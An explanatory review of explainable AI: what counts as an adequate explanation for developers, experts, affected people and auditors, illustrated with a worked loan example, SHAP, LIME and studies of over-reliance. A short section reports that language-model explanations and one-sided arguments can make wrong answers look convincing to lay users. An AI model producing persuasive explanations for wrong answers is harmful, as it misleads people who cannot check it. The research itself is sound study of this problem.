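# What counts as an adequate explanation of an AI system's output for different audiences

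## What is an explanation of an AI output, and who asks for one?

An explanation of an AI output is an account, given to someone, of why a system produced that output. The output may be a credit score, a diagnosis, a decision, a piece of text or an action. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for explaining outputs, and it has no agreed definition of its central term. Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI*, preferred a definition by Arrieta and colleagues that begins from the audience: an AI system is explainable if it gives details or reasons that make its workings clear to that audience. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED*, reached a similar view by comparing explanations with mathematical proofs. Any trained reader can check a proof, but there is no equivalent outside mathematics, so what counts as a valid explanation seems to depend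 on the recipient and the circumstances. Philosophical accounts of explanation and technical measures of its quality both try to narrow down what counts as valid.

### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

Some models can be understood by reading them directly. A linear model multiplies each input feature, such as income, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A small decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions. Anyone who has either model on paper can trace by hand how an input leads to an output.

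A black-box model does not allow this. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives two possible reasons: the model's calculations are too complicated for a human to understand, or its owner keeps them secret. As an example of secrecy, the paper cites Google's replacement of the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires.

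Both reasons are common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms that the Bank conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, largely because they had bought models from third parties, while 34% said they understood them completely. The most common type of model, with 32% of all uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. A patient reader could follow any one of the trees, but would find it much harder to follow the sum of several hundred.

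Neural networks are even harder to understand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, pointed out that the internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interdependent variables. Today's large language models have billions. Gomes and colleagues observed that an engineer can inspect every weight in a neural network and learn little. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, noted that even linear models and decision trees become difficult to understand once they involve many features.

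When people cannot read a model, they usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of what the model does, produced by a separate procedure after the model is built. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but that a complex model needs a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejected this approach for decisions with serious consequences and urged developers to build readable models from the start. The dispute is partly about accuracy, since Lundberg and Lee held that complex models often predict best on large datasets, and partly about faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches the model's actual behavior or computation. *GFGE* (2026) points out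 that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account automatically meets the recipient's need.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, called an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction, cohort-level if it concerns a subgroup, and global if it concerns the whole model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives an example from weather and climate models. A farmer deciding when to plant may need a local explanation of one forecast, while a government body setting water policy may need a global explanation of the model's overall behavior. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warned that features that matter across the whole model may not matter for a particular case, and vice versa.

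### Who asks, and what they want to know

Four audiences recur in the literature besides developers, who want to know why their system fails and how to repair it.

- A lay user has no special training in the domain or in AI and acts on an output. The typical question is "Can I rely on this?"
- An affected person is someone about whom others decide with the help of an AI system. Such a person asks "Why did this happen to me, and what could change it?"
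- A domain expert, such as a doctor or loan officer, uses the output to make a professional decision and asks "Does this fit what I know about the case?"
- An auditor checks the system from inside or outside the organisation and asks "Does it meet the standard?"

Researchers divide these audiences in slightly different ways. Bello and colleagues put lay users and affected parties in one group, but their situations differ enough to separate them, because a refused borrower cannot ignore the refusal the way a person who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore its answer. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sorted audiences by what they know. Doctors and bankers have high domain knowledge and low technical knowledge, developers have the opposite, auditors have a moderate amount of each, and patients and customers have little of either. According to Hind and colleagues,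 developers can use a complex account of a system's inner workings, loan officers want the terms of their own field but tolerate less complexity, and applicants need simple reasons without industry terms or formulas. These classifications are based on reasoning, not on measurements of what each group can absorb, and one person may belong to several groups, such as a doctor who is also a patient.

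Gomes and colleagues considered a model that detects cancer on X-rays. They proposed giving the engineer a heatmap of the image regions that most affect each layer of the network, perhaps with similar images from the training data. The oncologist would read in clinical terms that certain clumps of cells appear lighter than their surroundings, which indicates denser tissue and possibly a tumour. The patient would see X-rays labelled by doctors beside the same X-rays labelled by the model, as evidence that the two agree. A regulator would want a detailed understanding of how the model reaches its diagnoses, together with trial results. The patient's explanation is evidence of the model's general accuracy. It doesn't show why the model gave this X-ray its diagnosis, so it wouldn't help a patient who wanted to dispute that diagnosis.

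Wachter and colleagues distinguished three aims an explanation can serve for a person affected by a decision: understanding why the decision was made, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what to change to get a better result next time. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the system's internal logic. How far the law obliges anyone to serve them is a separate question.

### One refused loan

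A small example shows how several explanations can fit one output. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this rule, where income is in thousands of euros a year:

score = 40 + 0.8 × income − 12 × missed payments

The bank approves an application if the score is at least 60. An applicant with an income of 35 and one missed payment scores 40 + 28 − 12 = 56, so the bank refuses the loan. The rule is simple enough that a reader can check every explanation of the refusal against it.

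A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The contribution needs a point of comparison, and a natural one is the average applicant, who in this example has an income of 45 and 0.5 missed payments and so scores 40 + 36 − 6 = 70. For a linear model, the method of Lundberg and Lee multiplies each feature's weight by the distance between the applicant's value and the average value, on the assumption that the features are independent:

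- income: 0.8 × (35 − 45) = −8
- missed payments: −12 × (1 − 0.5) = −6

Together these account for the whole difference between the average applicant's score and this one's (70 − 8 − 6 = 56). Income counts for more than the missed payment only because the comparison is with the average applicant. If the comparison were with a person who has an income of 45, no missed payments and a score of 76, the figures would be −8 for income and −12 for the missed payment, so the missed payment would count for more.

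A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Wachter and colleagues define it as changing chosen variables while holding all others constant, and their ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. The applicant scored 56, 4 points short of the required 60. Each thousand euros of income adds 0.8 points, so an income of 40,000 euros would bring the score to exactly 60. With no missed payment, the score would be 68. Both statements are correct, but there is no common unit for deciding whether 5,000 euros or one missed payment is the smaller change.

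The applicant may be able to raise their income, but cannot undo a payment missed last year. If the record of the missed payment is wrong, though, the second counterfactual gives the applicant a reason to contest the decision. Neither counterfactual implies that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay. Sokol and Flach cautioned against this reading because an explanation can identify an action that changes the output without identifying a cause of anything in the world.

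A case-based explanation shows similar past cases with their known outcomes. Suppose that, of the 50 past borrowers most similar to the applicant, 9 defaulted (18%) and 41 repaid. These records help a loan officer judge whether refusal was sensible, but they do not explain why the score was 56, because the scoring rule does not use them. The officer would also want to compare the 18% with the base rate, which is the default rate among all the bank's borrowers, and consider the cost of a default.

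| Explanation of the refusal | Question it answers | Who is likely to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Income −8, missed payment −6, from an average of 70 | Which features pulled the score below the average, and by how much? | Developer, loan officer |
| Approval at an income of 40, or with no missed payment | What would have led to approval? | Applicant |
| 9 of the 50 most similar borrowers defaulted | How did loans to people like this turn out? | Loan officer |

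All three rows are true of the same refusal. But an applicant who received only the attribution would not learn that 5,000 euros more would have been enough, because the figures −8 and −6 measure distance from the average rather than from the threshold of 60. An officer who received only the counterfactuals would learn nothing about the risk of default. The auditor is not in the table because answering an auditor's question, such as whether the bank refuses too many people who would have repaid, requires evidence from many applications.

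### SHAP and LIME

Anyone can read the loan rule's weights and compute an attribution in two lines. A black-box model's weights are unavailable or meaningless, so the attribution has to come from the model's outputs. The two best-known methods for this are SHAP and LIME.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that and the actual output among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages the results over every possible order. In a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference. But suppose the bank deducted a further 10 points from anyone who had both an income under 40 and at least one missed payment. The applicant would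 then score 46. If income is added first, it accounts for −8 and the missed payment for −16, because the extra penalty applies only when both features have been added. In the opposite order, the missed payment accounts for −6 and income for −18. The averages are −13 for income and −11 for the missed payment, so the two features split the extra penalty equally.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions that add feature contributions together, only this way of sharing satisfies three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output. An absent feature must receive zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, whichever other features are present, its share must not fall. Software usually approximates the shares because exact computation grows quickly with the number of features, and 20 features already form more than a million combinations.

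LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model to these results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The simple model's weights are the explanation, and they hold only for inputs close to the original.

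Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that labeled internet posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts. But LIME's explanation of one output gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. A developer who saw this would know that the accuracy figure was misleading and that the data needed cleaning.

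In the Bank of England survey, 81% of the firms using AI employed some explainability method. The most common were feature importance, a general ranking of the features (72%), and Shapley values (64%). How readers interpret the results of these methods is less certain. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites studies of people working with AI in which explanations that did not suit the reader led to misplaced reliance, although the underlying evidence was technically correct.

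## By what standard is an explanation adequate?

All the explanations of the refused loan were correct, but none met everyone's needs. One response is to judge an explanation only by how well it matches the model, and to consider the audience only when deciding how to present it. Another is to make the audience part of the standard, so that the same explanation can be adequate for a loan officer and inadequate for the applicant.

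### Faithfulness to the model

*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) distinguishes a faithful explanation, which reflects how the system reached its decision, from a justification, which gives people a reason to accept the decision and need not have any connection with how the system reached it. If a loan officer tells a rejected applicant that borrowers with missed payments default more often, that may justify the refusal, but it is a faithful explanation only if missed payments actually lowered the applicant's score.

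A true explanation can meet this standard even if it makes the system look bad. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights the hospital's name on a cancer image. The name is a terrible basis for a diagnosis, but if the model relies on it, the heatmap is accurate and the fault lies in the model.

However, a faithful explanation can be arbitrarily long or difficult, and even a complete list of a neural network's weights would count as one. According to *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), information that a person cannot process is not an explanation for that person. A navigation system that gives its reasons only in speech explains nothing to a deaf user, and a complicated matter may be explainable to someone with an hour but not to someone with a minute. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue,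 Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal.

### An answer to somebody's question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that an explanation always answers a why-question, stated or implied, that compares two or more possibilities. Most of the authors covered in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of the social sciences for AI researchers, similarly hold that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than some alternative, which philosophers call the foil.

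Miller's review cites a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguished contrasts within one object, between objects and over time. The applicant who scored 56 could ask a question of each kind:

- "Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?" An income of 40,000 euros, or a record without the missed payment, would have led to approval.
- "Why did the bank refuse me and approve my neighbour?" The neighbour also missed one payment but earns 42,000 euros, and so scores 61.6. The answer is income.
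- "Why did the bank refuse me this year after approving me last year?" Last year the applicant had the same income and no missed payments, and scored 68. The answer is the missed payment.

The facts that explain a refusal depend on what the person is comparing it with, even when the rule is the same. A contrastive question is generally easier to answer than a request for the complete causes of an event, as the philosopher Peter Lipton argued. The difficulty is finding out which contrast a person has in mind. People are good at inferring this from each other, but Miller and colleagues warned in *Explainable AI* (2017) that an AI system may struggle to elicit it. A standard refusal letter, for example, isn't tailored to an applicant who wants to know why a neighbour was treated differently.

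Not every question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber thought that people often ask plain questions out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them. Peter Achinstein's theory accommodates both. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) describes explaining, in his theory, as an attempt to help another person understand something by answering a question. The question need not be about causes.

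Whether an explanation is adequate depends as much on its purpose as on its wording. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the system interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the manoeuvre protected someone's life, and a court wants to know which rules led to the damage and who is responsible. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote applies a similar test to medicine, treating a model's opacity as a problem insofar as it threatens two purposes: making sure that the model works beyond the data it learned from, and helping clinicians make good decisions with machines.

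These accounts are too permissive. Van Fraassen relied on a "relevance relation" to determine which facts count as an answer, and *Explanation from Specification* (2020) records the objection that he never specified what qualifies as a relevance relation. Rosenfeld and Richardson give an example in the spirit of Achinstein, in which a neural network scores how similar two pictures are. They suggest that showing the user both pictures can itself be the explanation. The pictures help the user check the score, but they don't show how the network computed it, so by Rosenfeld and Richardson's own definitions they are closer to a justification.

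### Could a pleasing falsehood be adequate?

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) defines a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. The paper says "good" remains ill-defined because the fit depends on the recipient, the goal and the circumstances. Taken on its own, the definition is awkward because an account that confirms what people already believe may fit best.

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused the loan because it had already lent too much that month. The statement is clear and blames nobody, but it is false. The applicant reapplies a month later, scores 56 again and is refused again.

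People may be easy to satisfy. Gilpin and colleagues worry that people will trust systems that don't deserve it, and they cite 1978 research by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people were content with "placebic" information, which has the grammatical form of a reason but no useful content. The risk of misplaced trust is greatest when the company supplying an explanation and the people receiving it have conflicting interests, since the company may then gain from a misleading explanation.

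The usual reply is that every explanation must be faithful, whatever its audience. Leue and colleagues propose to make correctness part of the definition of an explanation, alongside understandability. The audience's needs then determine which faithful explanation to give. The attribution of −8 and −6 and the counterfactual of 5,000 euros both meet this requirement, while the story about the bank's lending does not. The choice between the first two depends on the applicant's purpose.

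Researchers disagree about how accurate an explanation must be to be adequate. Some philosophers hold that only true explanations produce understanding, while others think distorted or even false ones can too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) found no consensus on which view suits AI. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends the field's habit of putting interpretability ahead of completeness and even realism. This defence has some merit, because LIME's simple model can show a developer that the word "Posting" is influencing an output, even though the model is false of a complex classifier as a whole.

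A reasonable minimum is that an explanation be true about whatever the recipient will act on. The applicant doesn't need the full formula, but any figure given for the income that would lead to approval must be correct. How often a short account of a complex model can meet even this minimum is partly a mathematical question.

### What the recipient can now do

Another way to exclude empty explanations is to test the recipient. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) proposed that an explanation is good to the extent that its audience can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A second condition excludes answers that are right by luck.

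*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into six groups of abilities drawn from philosophy, psychology, education and computer science. Its running example is a system that ranks job applicants.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising | The hiring manager knows that the output puts April in tenth place |
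| Assessing | April can judge whether her rejection depended on a protected attribute |
| Predicting | A job consultant can foresee that the system will rank April well |
| Intervening | April can change her application to improve her rank, or a developer can change the system |
| Explaining | The hiring manager can tell April why she was rejected |
| Designing | A developer can specify the parts of a suitable system and how they work together |

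The later abilities tend to be harder to acquire, but Speith and colleagues do not regard them as better for everyone. An auditor who checks the system for fairness needs to assess its statistical behavior and predict whether it will stay fair, but April can improve her next application without either ability. A person can also have a harder ability without an easier one. Someone who knows nothing about recruitment might be able to explain how the system reached a ranking but not judge whether the ranking was appropriate.

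*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) draws a broader distinction between "enabledness", or knowing how to do or decide something, and "comprehension", or knowing that something is the case. The counterfactual about 5,000 euros gives the applicant a good deal of enabledness but little comprehension.

Critics object that abilities don't always match understanding. A person who understands a system may lack the words to explain it, and a person who doesn't may recite an explanation from memory or guess an output. Speith and colleagues answer that reciting and guessing don't count as explaining and predicting, and that careful testing can detect the difference. Researchers can ask people to put an explanation in their own words, or to predict many cases instead of one. If a system has two possible outputs, someone who guesses by tossing a coin has a 1 in 2 chance of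 getting one case right, but less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten in a row right. Speith and colleagues concede that abilities may not capture everything philosophers mean by understanding, but claim that they are the most useful thing to measure.

An ability test would catch the bank's false story, because an applicant who believed it would wrongly predict approval the following month. But it would not catch every falsehood. If a model uses postcodes in a city where incomes differ greatly between districts, an explanation that mentions only income might let applicants predict most outputs while hiding the feature a court would care about. To expose the omission, a tester would need to include high-income applicants from poor districts. The abilities view therefore still needs a check on faithfulness.

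### Krishnan's argument against making explanation the goal

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that explanation is the right target. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argued that "interpretability" and related words lack a precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can establish whether a technical feature provides it. People who demand interpretability usually want something further, such as a justification or an assurance that a system does not discriminate. Interpretability is only one possible solution to these problems, and treating it as the goal draws attention away from the others. For instance, a bank can check whether it treats two groups equally by comparing its decisions on applicants with similar records, without examining how the model works.

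Krishnan also argued that a causal account may be the wrong kind of explanation. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing *Against Interpretability*, relates a comparison with a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description could be accurate and still give no reason to believe the answer.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model that nobody can explain. People have trusted paracetamol for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it works, because trust in medicines depends more on trials and on the institutions behind them. Understanding an algorithm can also reduce trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates donor organs by legitimate factors, except that it reduces the chances of patients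 who drive red sports cars.

The paracetamol example is stronger than the sports car one. Transparency exposed the defect in the organ algorithm, though it did not make the algorithm acceptable, and the patients who lost trust in it were right to do so. If the algorithm had been opaque, they might have kept trusting it until somebody noticed a pattern in the results.

Speith and colleagues agree with Krishnan that no single kind of understanding serves every aim, but they reject the conclusion that researchers should consider only the aims. Different aims often call for the same abilities. And even if a system meets every technical requirement, people may need some way to know that it does. Krishnan's alternatives also work better for questions about many outputs than for questions about one. If the missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to somebody else, comparing refusal rates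 will not reveal the error, but an explanation that mentions the payment might. Krishnan did not claim that the case for abandoning interpretability was decisive, and the argument is weakest for an affected person contesting a single decision.

### Does a person's role predict what they need?

Developers often have to choose an explanation before they know who will read it, and the obvious basis for choosing is the reader's role. In two interview studies, researchers asked people directly what they need from an explanation.

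Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Sixteen were men, and all had postgraduate degrees. The researchers expected all of them to want explanations, and better ones than they usually got, but only about half expressed an interest. Three said explicitly that they wanted to know how the AI works, although 11 said that they or other people sometimes need to examine the technical details. Participants talked about other people's need for explanations more often than their own.

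They wanted much besides an explanation of an output. They were more interested in the data, including what the developers had used to train the system and whether it resembled the data the system would meet in practice. They also wanted to see cases at the edge of the system's competence, change inputs and watch what happened, and talk to people. One participant used to sit beside the developers and ask "dumb questions", and had learned more about a complicated model from a stranger on YouTube than from any official explanation.

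A participant's role was only a loose guide to what they wanted. All but two participants had experience of more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same things. Hoffman and colleagues still organised their results by role, in a "Playbook" that lists what people want explained, whom they need to reach and what developers should be careful about. Program managers, for example, wanted access to vendors they could trust, and trainers needed to be able to show users how a system fails and misleads. Because everyone in the sample had worked with such systems, the Playbook is better evidence about professionals than about lay users or refused applicants.

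*Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) reports early results from interviews with 71 people who develop or use large language models in ten private organisations. The information they discussed most often was design decisions (53% of participants), followed by the system's rationale for an output (47%). The model's limits came up in 22% of interviews, and a confidence value for each output in 2%.

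In this study, needs varied with role. Developers wanted technical information for choosing and debugging models, while designers and product managers were more concerned with what to disclose to customers. Some groups were very small, though. Every end user wanted to know who had created the model, but end users made up only 2% of the sample, or one or two people.

Confidence values may still be useful despite their low figure, because people can only ask for what they have thought of. Several participants who deployed AI systems admitted they did not know what harms the systems might cause, so they could not ask for information about those harms. Participants also never mentioned many of the items that earlier research had identified. Balayn and colleagues concluded that regulators cannot rely on stated needs alone to decide what companies must disclose. A person's role is a reasonable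 first guide to what explanation they need, but what they are trying to do and already know seems likely to matter more.

### Measuring adequacy

If people's requests are an unreliable guide, researchers have to measure what explanations achieve. One method is to ask people to predict the model's output for new cases. An applicant who knows that 5,000 euros more would have been enough can predict approval for a person with an income of 41,000 euros and one missed payment, who scores 60.8. But the applicant cannot predict the refusal of a person with an income of 50,000 euros and two missed payments, who scores 56. The counterfactual was adequate for planning a new application but not for learning the rule. Prediction is also a limited measure, because a person may predict a bad model perfectly and follow its mistakes.

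A second measure is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of which are right. A group of people decides whether to follow each one, first without explanations and then with them.

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| System right, people accept | 72 | 78 |
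| System right, people reject (under-reliance) | 8 | 2 |
| System wrong, people accept (over-reliance) | 14 | 19 |
| System wrong, people reject | 6 | 1 |

A third measure, decision accuracy, is the share of final decisions that are correct. In this invented example, explanations raise it from 78% to 79%, even though people now catch only one of the system's 20 errors instead of six. Accuracy rises because people accept more of the system's outputs, but accepting all of them would have given 80% without any explanations. If wrongly accepting an output does much more damage than wrongly rejecting one, the explanations have made things worse. Reporting only accuracy, or only how often people agree with the system, would hide this.

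The easiest way to judge an explanation is to ask people whether they are satisfied with it or feel that they understand. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* gives this some support by holding that members of the target group are the authority on what makes them understand. Speith and colleagues would exclude self-reports, because they cannot show whether people who feel they understand can use that understanding.

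The experimental evidence favours Speith and colleagues. They cite a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil had people explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that the participants had consistently overestimated their understanding of the objects. Langer's participants were satisfied with reasons that told them nothing. Neither study concerned AI, but both found that people can think better of an explanation than it deserves. The opposite can happen too. Hoffman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and others in which explanations reduced people's confidence in a final decision, which is a benefit if the decision was wrong.

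### Language models as substitute audiences

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried to simulate the audience. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, to rate explanations while playing a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Three of the five explanation methods, SHAP, LIME and DiCE (which produces counterfactuals), explained single outputs, and the other two summarised the effects of features across a dataset. GPT-5.4 scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, which gave 138,016 ratings.

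In the main comparison, which used only text explanations, clarity had the highest average rating (5.70) and actionability (help with taking the right next step) had the lowest (2.89). SHAP scored highest on faithfulness and transparency, and DiCE on clarity and actionability. The simulated end user generally gave the lowest ratings. Persona accounted for about 71% of the variation in simplicity ratings, but only 7% of the variation in faithfulness ratings.

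These differences between personas are weak evidence about real audiences, because the instructions partly produced them. The end-user prompt described a person with no technical background who "just want[s] a clear, simple explanation". A model that follows this prompt will rate technical explanations lower for their complexity, whether or not real users would. Each persona also had one fixed description, whereas Hoffman and colleagues found large differences between people in the same role.

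Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the simulated ratings with those of 48 people recruited online, who each judged six explanations of a single case about whether a telephone customer would leave. Across the four text explanations and the eight qualities, the average human and simulated ratings had a correlation of 0.69. But the researchers averaged the personas together, so the comparison did not test whether the simulated end user resembles end users or the simulated manager resembles managers. Some of the correlation may also come from both people and the model rating clarity above actionability in general, which would not help anyone choose between explanations. On actionability alone the correlation was −0.89, so the model tended to give lower ratings to the explanations people found more useful for action, but this figure is very uncertain because it is based on only four explanations.

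Another problem is that the language model's faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the results of a technical test that removes the features an explanation ranks as most important and measures how much the output changes. The ratings correlated much more strongly (up to 0.75) with stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. The language model was given the explanation and a description of the case, but could not run the underlying model to check.

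These ratings measure only how good an explanation seems. The study did not measure whether anyone, real or simulated, could predict an output, reject a wrong one or make a better decision after reading an explanation. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend the method for screening large numbers of explanations before researchers test a smaller selection on people.

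## What helps a lay user judge whether to rely on an answer?

Lay users often ask a chatbot about a rash or a physics problem because they cannot work out the answer themselves, so they may not notice a mistake. In experiments, the most common error is over-reliance, where users accept a wrong output.

Developers hoped that explanations would reduce over-reliance, because poor reasoning should help users spot a wrong answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that earlier experiments mostly did not find this effect. When people and the AI were about equally good at a task, explanations tended to make people accept more of the AI's outputs, both right and wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. On the cases the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have alone.

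### Why a fluent reason persuades

A lay reader can see whether an explanation is coherent, uses suitable terms and leads to the stated conclusion, but a language model can write an explanation with all these qualities for a wrong answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore separates plausibility (how sensible an explanation seems) from utility (whether it helps people reach their goal). Plausible explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the explanations of right answers differ noticeably from those of wrong answers.

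Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high school graduates and questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of the same size also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

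| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues published the first and last columns, and the middle one can be calculated from them because half the answers were wrong. They concluded that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive without being informative. That seems too harsh on the traces, since nearly all the extra answers people accepted after seeing them were right. It is a fairer description of the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by five percentage points, though that is only about five judgements because each group judged about 100 wrong answers.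 Arguments for and against look promising because they lowered acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of right ones. But 40% of the judgements in that group were still mistaken, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations from a language model, the figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations by human experts helped less (68.3% and 36.2%). Even with the language model's explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

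The difference may arise because LSAT questions contain most of what a reader needs to answer them. A reader can compare an explanation with the question and notice a step that does not follow. Someone who has forgotten their physics cannot check the equations in a physics explanation this way.

### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues built a general account on this idea, arguing that people choose strategically whether to rely on an output by weighing the effort of checking it against the benefit of being right. Some other researchers attribute over-reliance to cognitive biases, such as a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

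Suppose a right answer is worth ten minutes of a person's effort, the system is right 80% of the time, and checking always exposes an error and leads to the right answer. Accepting an answer without checking then loses two minutes' worth of value on average (20% of ten), so checking is worthwhile if it takes one minute but not if it takes six. An explanation that shortens the check from six minutes to one can therefore reduce over-reliance, but an explanation that takes six minutes to read probably won't.

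In many earlier experiments, the explanation did little to make the AI's answer easier to check. In one, people had to estimate the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed estimates for each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much effort as estimating the meal from scratch.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested when explanations reduce over-reliance on AI in five studies with 731 participants, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance. In harder ones, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, and over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand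 and on explanations for difficult mazes.

This is good evidence that over-reliance can be avoided, but mazes are unusually easy to check because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it crosses a wall. An explanation of a diagnosis may be just as easy to read but give a lay user nothing they can verify, and simplifying it would not change that. The calculation also implies that users have less reason to check more accurate systems. If the system in the example were right 98% of the time, even a one-minute check would take more time than it saved, so a sensible user would skip it and miss the remaining errors unless a mistake would do serious harm.

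Designers can also force people to think, for instance by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject correct outputs more often. Participants performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### Source documents as an explanation

Another way to make checking easier is to show the user the documents behind an answer. Chatbots often provide links for this purpose, but in a 2025 experiment by Kim and others, participants opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. The answers with sources still led to less over-reliance, perhaps because people could tell something about the sources' quality from their names.

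In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people without fact-checking expertise to assess eight claims each, taken from professional fact-checking websites. For every claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false, a percentage for its certainty and, depending on the group, an explanation. The same page also gave all three groups one-click access to two source documents, with the publishers' names removed.

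One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The model classified this as false with 31% certainty. The first group saw only the verdict and the percentage. The second saw reasons for the verdict, such as that the claim distorted a quotation. According to the full quotation, a well-placed windmill could repay the energy in three years or less. The third group saw which passages raised or lowered the model's certainty.

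Participants chose either to use the model's verdict or to do more research, with five minutes for each claim. Half the verdicts were wrong.

| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Incorrect verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| All participants | 73.4% | 35.7% |

People clearly distinguished correct verdicts from incorrect ones, but the differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. Warren and colleagues had expected the account of the model's uncertainty to help most, but some participants found it contradictory and confusing.

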